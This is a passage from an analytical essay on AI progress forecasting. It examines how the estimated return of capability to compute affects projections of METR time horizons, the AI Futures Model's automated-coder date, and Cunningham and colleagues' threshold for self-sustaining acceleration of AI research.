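Noise adds to the bias because the method selects the model with the least compute, and so tends to pick models whose compute estimates are too low. An inefficient first model also makes later progress look too fast. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that carelessly annualizing this difference would give a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. One of Scher's score levels gave 30,000× a year, which Anson Ho treats as an obvious outlier.

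Missing data may bias the result the other way. The most efficient models may be absent from the sample because their developers don't publish training compute.

#### What they imply about the return

Ho and colleagues also measured how much capability rose at a fixed amount of compute, again without using k. The median rise was about 0.4 units a year. Dividing this by the natural logarithm of their tenfold yearly saving in compute gives a k of 0.17, close to the family average of 0.168. The inputs are noisy, so the close match is partly luck, but it gives no reason to think the family estimate is far off.

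For the time horizon, rearranging the residual formula gives ε = h / (c + a). The values in the table come from this formula, with compute quadrupling each year.

| Algorithmic progress a year | Return if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Return if it doubles every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 10× | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 16× | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 60× | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The 131-day column is the better match for Scher's estimates, since both describe models released since 2023. In that column, his median of 16× implies a return of 0.46, close to the 0.454 from model families. If catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier, the true return over this period was higher. It would be higher still if the compute of the best models grew less than fourfold a year, as it did for a time after GPT-4.

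## How much do published forecasts depend on the return?

Published forecasts depend more on how the return changes as AIs improve, and on which rate of algorithmic progress the forecaster pairs with it, than on the size of the return. Three models use the return for different purposes. Whitfill and colleagues project the time horizon under slower compute growth. The AI Futures Model predicts when AI could replace a company's programmers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

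### Slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues get their dates for one-month tasks at 50 percent success, 2033 under OpenAI's spending plans and 2029 on the old trend, from a single rule:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The return cancels out of this rule as long as it stays constant, so returns of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 2033.

The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. It assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 pace. Projected compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows.

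The slowdown has to be severe to delay a one-month horizon by four years. In November 2025 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is six doublings away. At seven months per doubling, AIs would reach it in mid-2029. If the slowdown began abruptly in January 2028, a little over two doublings would remain, and each would have to take about 27 months to push the date back to 2033. By the rule above, compute would then double about a quarter as often as before.

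Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. One-month tasks at 80 percent success arrive seven years late instead of four.

#### If the return falls

With a falling return, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. For this version, Whitfill and colleagues re-estimated how strongly experiments drive algorithmic progress so that the model still matched past horizons.

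To see why the delay is longer, suppose a milestone needs 10 more doublings of compute if the return is constant and 14 if it falls. Suppose also that compute doubles twice a year for three years, then once every two years.

| | Constant return | Falling return |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 14 |
| Years to the milestone without a slowdown | 5 | 7 |
| Years with the slowdown | 11 | 19 |
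| Delay | 6 | 12 |

The four extra doublings take two years at the old pace of compute growth but eight at the new one. A falling return therefore causes a longer delay when compute growth also slows.

#### What has happened since

Compute growth has not clearly slowed so far. Spending is still growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

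Up to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. OpenAI's spending is now growing about that fast even before accounting for falling compute prices, though it also covers serving users. The slowdown that causes the delay is projected to start around 2028, so these figures don't yet test it.

The supply of chips is growing only about 2.5-fold a year, which is a separate reason to expect slower growth around then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their compute can grow faster than the supply for a while.

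Suppose these three companies start with a quarter of the world total in mid-2025 and quadruple their compute each year, while the total grows 2.5-fold. They would be using all of it by about mid-2028. After that, their compute could double at most 1.3 times a year instead of twice, and by the rule above the horizon's doubling time would be about 50 percent longer. This slowdown is much milder than the one behind the 2033 date.

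Horizons have grown much faster than forecast. A seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about 9 hours in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a work week is more than four times that, or roughly 15 months ahead of the trend. METR's newer task suites account for part of the difference. But one-week tasks, which the forecast delayed by five years because of the falling return, seem to have become feasible before compute growth slowed.

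The rule seems to have failed. The horizon recently doubled about 3.3 times a year, which under the rule would require compute to grow roughly tenfold a year. Either algorithms improved faster than the growth in compute would predict, or the return rose.

From a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, one-month tasks are only about two doublings away.

| Doubling time from November 2026 | One-month tasks at 50 percent success |
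|---|---|
| 3.6 months, the recent pace | Mid-2027 |
| 7 months, the old trend | Early 2028 |
| 27 months, the severe slowdown starting at once | Mid-2031 |

Measurements of such long horizons are uncertain, but even if the true horizon were only 20 hours, the old trend would reach one-month tasks in the second half of 2028. The 2033 date now looks much too late, mostly for reasons unrelated to the size of the return.

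### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, predicts when companies will have an "automated coder". The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The original version works in three steps:

1. The developers estimate how effective compute has grown and match it with METR's horizons, which gives a curve of horizon against effective compute.
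2. They extend the curve to the horizon they think an automated coder needs, and read off the effective compute required.
3. They project when a company will have that much, allowing for changes in compute growth and for AI's help with research.

The return per doubling is the slope of the curve in the first step. One of the developers estimated that effective compute rose 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings, from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's horizon rose 26-fold or 61-fold between those models, which implies a return of 0.35 or 0.45, close to the 0.454 from model families.

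The size of the slope matters little here, for the same reason that it cancels in a plain extrapolation. If the developers misestimate the past growth of effective compute, the forecast date hardly changes, as long as they project future growth with the same error.

#### How much easier each doubling gets

The shape of the curve matters far more. It depends on a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, here written g. Each doubling of the horizon takes g times as many doublings of effective compute as the one before. If the first takes d, then N of them take

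d × (1 − g^N) / (1 − g)

When g is 1, every horizon doubling takes the same number of effective compute doublings, d, so the return is constant. When g is below 1, the return rises. At g = 0.9, for example, it is 2.9 times its starting value after ten horizon doublings. When g is below 1, the total number of effective compute doublings needed also never exceeds d / (1 − g), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

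The next table shows how g interacts with the horizon an automated coder needs. The assumptions are an 80 percent horizon of half an hour at the start, a first doubling that takes 5.5 months (the developers' original median), steady growth in effective compute, and a work year of 2,000 hours.

| g | Years to a one-year horizon | Years to a three-year horizon | Years to a 125-year horizon | Years to an infinite horizon |
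|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 8.7 | Never |
| 1.05 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 13.9 | Never |

The required horizon barely affects the date at 0.9, but at 1, raising it from one year to 125 years delays the date by more than three years. The developers disagreed about this requirement, with Daniel Kokotajlo's median at three years and Eli Lifland's at around 125.

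#### Why the developers set it below 1

They mainly argue that AIs will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length. Such an AI has no finite horizon, so the curve must reach infinity at some point, which a power law never does. They also argue that later doublings need fewer new skills, because an AI that can manage a one-year project may already have most of what it needs for a two-year project.

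Neither argument gives a value for g. Kokotajlo accepts that the horizon could stay on a straight line for years and then jump. He thought the faster growth since 2024 was probably not the start of the predicted upturn, because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, whose scores nobody expects to grow to infinity. Companies had also been expanding reinforcement learning from a very low base, which they can't keep doing at the same rate.

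In a list of the time horizon's limitations, METR (2026) accepts the argument for an eventual upturn but objects that the forecast is highly sensitive to the upturn's exact shape, on which there is little data. METR also questions what a three-year horizon means, because most projects of that length involve working with other people, while its tasks are all self-contained.

Another objection is that the infinite horizon follows from how METR defines its measure, and choosing a different measure wouldn't make a capable AI arrive any sooner. The developers reply that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace programmers, so it is a reasonable way to estimate the effective compute required. This is a reason to use the horizon as a milestone, but it doesn't make g any easier to estimate.

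#### How far the date moves

One reader set g to 1 on the model's website and got an automated coder in 2042. This is plausible, because one of the developers got January 2040 with g set to 0.99. But the result depends heavily on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's original settings, setting g to 1 moved the date by only five years, from 2029 to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this parameter alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

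A date as late as 2042 depends on the model's projection that growth in compute and staff will slow. If effective compute grew steadily, even the 125-year requirement in the table would take only 8.7 years when g is 1, which would mean 2034. A higher g leaves more of the required progress to be made in the slow years, much as a falling return does in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues.

The parameter now matters less because progress has been faster. In its first-quarter 2026 update, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon from three years to one, citing the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

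If the first doubling takes four months and the requirement is one year, the calculation in the table gives 2.4 years when g is 0.9 and 4.0 years when g is 1, a difference of about a year and a half. With the slower doubling time and the 125-year requirement, the difference is almost five years.

#### Replacing the time horizon

In their next update, the developers gave most weight to a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. They criticized the time horizon because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder and people disagree strongly about g.

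A simplified version of the new method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

This removes most of the dependence on g, because the target is only a few doublings away. If uplift grew somewhat faster or slower than exponentially, the error would have little time to build up. The main weakness is the data, since the current uplift estimate of 2 draws on staff surveys and personal judgement. If the true uplift were 1.2, uplift minus one would have to double 6.6 times, which would take 33 months.

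METR also moved away from the horizon in its simpler model, which has 8 parameters instead of 33. That model predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development around 2032.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a threshold of a 15 percent rise in research productivity per extra ECI point. The actual rise is about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, Anthropic's research would have to become 15 percent more productive just by switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

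In symbols, their condition is

r × x × k > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, x is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point, and k is the number of ECI points gained per natural-log unit of effective compute. Solving for x gives a threshold of 1 / (r × k). If each doubling of effective compute adds p points, then k = p / 0.693, and

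threshold = 0.693 / (r × p)

When r is 1, research effort has to double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. Each doubling of efficiency brings p points, so those p points together must double research effort. The smaller p is, the more each point has to raise research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year. With p at 4.5, the threshold is 15 percent.

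The 9 percent comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, while Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

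#### Recomputing it for a lower return

The second column below keeps r at 1. The last two columns use algorithmic progress calculated from the index itself, assuming the best score rises 14 points and compute quadruples each year. Research effort triples each year throughout.

| ECI points per doubling | Threshold with r fixed at 1 | Algorithmic progress implied by the index | Threshold with that progress |
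|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 15% | 2.2× a year | 22% |
| 3.7 | 19% | 3.4× a year | 17% |
| 2.8 | 25% | 8× a year | 13% |
| 1.4 | 50% | 256× a year | 10% |

With r fixed, a lower return makes self-sustaining acceleration much harder. For this to happen at 2.8 points per doubling, a 16-point gain would have needed to make researchers about 50 times as productive, compared with 12 times at 4.5 points, and the reported productivity increase was fourfold.

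In the last column, a lower return makes acceleration easier. The two doublings of compute a year account for 2 × p points of the index's rise, and algorithms account for the rest. Substituting this into the formula gives

threshold = ln 3 / (14 − 2p)

where ln 3 is the yearly growth of research effort on a natural-log scale. A lower return means that algorithms contributed more of the 14 points. Since research effort still only tripled each year, each unit of research growth must have produced more capability.

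The right column depends on where the figure for algorithmic progress comes from. Cunningham and colleagues take threefold progress from the 2024 language-model study and the return from the ECI. Combined with fourfold compute growth, these imply that the index rises about 16 points a year, slightly more than it actually has risen. At 2.8 points per doubling, the same progress and compute growth would imply about 10 points a year. A forecaster who lowers the return without changing algorithmic progress therefore gets a threshold that doesn't fit recent history.

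All the thresholds in the table are above 9 percent. The threshold in the bottom row is close to that, but it requires algorithms to improve 256-fold a year, well above the central estimates. At the family average of 2.8, the threshold is 13 percent. With r at 1, 9 percent would be enough only if the return were at least 8 points per doubling, nearly twice the figure Cunningham and colleagues use.

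#### What else moves the threshold

Research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort had grown fivefold a year over the period that produced the index trend, every threshold in the last column would be 46 percent higher, and the 13 percent would become 19 percent. The recent growth in agent use may not have affected the index yet, so the growth rates of research effort and the index may not match.

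The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The figure for the latest models could therefore be above the threshold even if the average is 9 percent.

A falling return adds another term to the condition for accelerating capability. Cunningham and colleagues set this term to about zero because they treat the return as roughly constant. If the return fell by 3.4 percent with each doubling of effective compute, as in the earlier example, the 15 percent threshold would rise to about 16 percent, assuming that past progress doesn't make new algorithms easier or harder to find.

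Improvements that need more compute could matter much more. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, with A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T², and better algorithms add nothing until T exceeds A again. A researcher who measured the return to compute there would find an elasticity of 2 and might assume the same for algorithms, whose true elasticity would be zero. No gain in research productivity could then sustain an acceleration without more compute. Real algorithms are probably less extreme, but the example shows why the slope of capability against compute can overstate how strongly AI research feeds back into capability.

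### Which conclusions survive

The conclusion that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration holds at every return in the table, though it rests on a rough survey-based estimate of productivity. How far it was from doing so varies with the return, but a forecaster can't work out that distance from the return alone. At a return of 2.8, the reported 9 percent is little more than a third of the threshold if r stays at 1, but about two thirds of it if algorithmic progress matches the index.

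Slower compute growth delays long horizons at any positive return, so this part of the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues also holds. The length of the delay depends on whether the return is constant and whether algorithmic progress slows too. The calendar dates have been the least accurate part, because the horizon grew about twice as fast as the trend the forecast started from.

An automated coder could arrive around 2030 without a rising return if the horizon keeps doubling every four months and a one-year horizon is enough. If the coder needs a 125-year horizon and inputs grow more slowly, the same forecast depends on g being below 1. The disagreement about g therefore matters most to people who think an automated coder needs a very long horizon.
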